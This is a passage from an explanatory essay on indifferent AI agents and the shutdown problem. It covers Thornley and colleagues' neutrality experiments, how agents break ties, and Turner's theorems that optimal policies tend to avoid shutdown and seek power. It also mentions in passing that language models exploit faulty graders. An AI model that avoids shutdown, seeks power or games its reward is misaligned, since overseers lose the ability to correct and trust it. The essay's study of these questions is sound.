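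In another experiment, the researchers stopped adjusting the rewards for episode length and varied the value of the coin at one length from 0.01 to 100, while the coin at the other length stayed at 1. For values between 0.1 and 10, neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to a split of about 89:11. The agents still chose the less valuable length fairly often, so their random choices didn't depend on the two lengths being equally valuable.

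The shrinking reward carries information, because it ranks an even mixture of lengths above every other policy. If Thornley and colleagues had left out the shrinking factor, a perfect short episode and a perfect long one would both have earned 1, and noisy updates could have made the policy wander as in the two-arm bandit. The shrinking factor moves the policy back toward an even mixture. A good rock-paper-scissors player also picks at random, because opponents can exploit a predictable player, but may still care a great deal about winning. These experiments show that training can produce even choices, but they don't show that an agent facing a tie would choose evenly without such training.

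Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that these agents give up too much. Even if a longer episode offers far more coins, a neutral agent still takes the short one half the time, and the grid's designer can make the resulting loss arbitrarily large. The usefulness scores don't show this loss because they compare an agent only with the best policy for the length it chose. An agent that is indifferent to one feature of an outcome can therefore do badly on the features it cares about.

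### Doing nothing

An agent can stand still only if one of its actions leaves it in place and something makes it take that action. Thornley and colleagues trained agents whose only actions were moves in four directions on a grid, so they could stay in place only by walking into a wall. At the start of training, each agent was equally likely to move in any direction, so one that never received a reward would have wandered around the grid.

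Atari agents have a null action, which the standard software for these games lists first. NumPy's argmax breaks ties by choosing the first entry, so a greedy Q-learner that uses it and has all-zero values would choose the null action at every step. If a programmer moved "fire" to the top of the list, the same agent would fire at every step.

A legged robot that applies no force won't necessarily stand still. Hopper, for example, falls over without active control. The robots that did stand still in earlier experiments were receiving a survival reward or an entropy bonus.

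For a language model, the closest thing to doing nothing is to end its reply immediately. A model trained on full answers is unlikely to do this, even if it has no reason to continue. Szeider's agents, which had no external task, found something to do in all 18 runs, although their prompt encouraged them to explore.

### Picking evenly

An agent needs a mechanism that evens out the probabilities if it is to choose equally often among options with equal rewards. Random tie-breaking in the code, Thornley and colleagues' shrinking reward, and an entropy bonus when the updates contain little noise all do this. Without such a mechanism, a policy can wander among the options or settle on an arbitrary one, depending on the update rule. Fully trained language models often give the same answer almost every time when asked to pick at random.

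Whether an agent picks evenly also depends on which options are counted. If a shelf holds nine cans of tomato soup and one of mushroom, a shopper who picks evenly among the cans takes tomato 90% of the time, while one who picks evenly between the flavours takes it 50%. Similarly, suppose an agent in one of the grids must make two particular moves in a row to reach the button before time runs out. If it picks evenly among four directions at each step, it presses the button in only one attempt out of 16, so picking directions evenly leads to a very uneven choice of episode lengths.

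An agent with no preferences has no reason to pick evenly, because it doesn't rank an even split above an uneven one. An agent with a goal may have such a reason, for instance to avoid being predictable.

### Keeping options open

An agent that maximises total entropy tends to keep its options open, as in the three-in-four example. It isn't indifferent, though, because it ranks policies by their entropy.

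Turner, Smith and colleagues make a better-known argument for the same prediction in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at NeurIPS 2021). They fix an environment, vary the reward function, and ask what the best policy does for most reward functions.

Suppose that at every step an agent can go to room A, go to room B or switch itself off permanently. The rewards per step for the three states are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, and the agent maximises its average reward over the long run. Its best policy is to go to the state with the reward of 2 and stay there. The off state has that reward in only two of the six possible assignments, so in the other four the agent should avoid shutdown. With 999 rooms instead of two, the off state would be best in one of every thousand assignments.

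Turner and colleagues' theorem generalises this counting argument to the permutations of any reward function, which are all the ways to reassign its values to different states. If one group of final states contains a copy of another, at least as many permutations favour ending up in the larger group as in the smaller one. Because the off state is usually a single state with no way out, the best policies tend to avoid it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that a state leading only to itself rules out other options, so only a very particular reward function makes an agent shut down.

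The original paper showed that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the permutations in a small example environment. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this lower bound to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They add that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

None of this predicts what an agent with no preferences does. If all three states in the example give a reward of 1, reassigning the rewards changes nothing, and every policy is optimal, including switching off at once. The theorem still holds, but only trivially, because the number of permutations that strictly favour survival and the number that strictly favour shutdown are both zero.

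Turner and colleagues' measure of power gives the same result. They take the best return available from a state, subtract the reward for being in that state now, and average over a range of reward functions. They then scale this average so that it doesn't grow with the length of the future. If the reward is always c, the measure equals c in every state, so no action leads to more power than another.

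The theorem describes agents that have definite goals unknown to the observer. In the three-state example, an agent whose goals favour survival never switches itself off. An agent that picks at random, with equal odds, among the three actions also tends to avoid the off state, with a two in three chance at each step, but it has less than a 2% chance of lasting ten steps and does nothing to protect its future options.

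*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to trained agents, with the same limit. Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that has learned some reward function that fits its training, and then enters an unfamiliar situation. For each reward function that favours shutdown there, they swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting, which gives other reward functions that don't favour shutdown. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these reward functions, it will probably avoid shutdown.

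Thorstad disputes this assumption because training also affects behaviour in new situations. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even though it has never seen one. Both sides are arguing about which preferences an agent has learned, so their arguments don't cover an agent that has learned none.

### From learners to indifferent agents

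A learner that receives no useful reward isn't necessarily indifferent. Alexander Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes a policy by changing the network, and that the resulting policy need not value reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. An agent that learned to eat pizza because it was rewarded for doing so might keep eating it after the reward stops.

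His argument is about policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, and it weakens the inference from zero reward to indifference. If every answer earns zero under GRPO, a language model that can solve mathematics problems will keep solving them rather than start to treat right and wrong answers as equal, because its weights don't change.

Informative rewards can also produce real ties between actions, as in Catch while the ball was still high. This is closer to the shopper's situation than any experiment with zero reward, because the agent has a goal and must do something. The agent's preferred move kept changing during training, but after training a greedy agent would keep the preference left by the last update.

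Critics of Turner's essay reply that it covers a narrow class of learners, and that language models that exploit faulty graders do pursue reward. If a model pursued only reward and correctly predicted that every option would give the same amount, it would be fully indifferent. Its training would still affect which option it took, but through habits rather than a ranking of the options.

We may be able to learn about indifferent agents from these experiments because a tie in reward and a tie in preferences have the same effect. In both cases, a ranking can't select the act, so something else must. In learners, this can be the initial weights, noise in the updates or the order of a list. Thinking longer doesn't help an agent that ranks nothing, because it must also choose how to break the tie, and it doesn't prefer tossing a coin to taking the nearest option. Eventually a habit, a default or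 chance has to determine what it does.

By that argument, every indifferent agent needs a tie-breaker, but they need not all have the same one. A learner's tie-breaker can change with each update, but once training ends, it is fixed in the model's weights. An agent with goals may also have reasons to adopt a particular rule, such as taking the quickest option or asking its user. Results from one system therefore apply to another only to the extent that both break ties in the same way. For example, an untrained robot's random movements are poor evidence about a language model, which was trained on many descriptions of people who don't care what happens and may imitate any of them.
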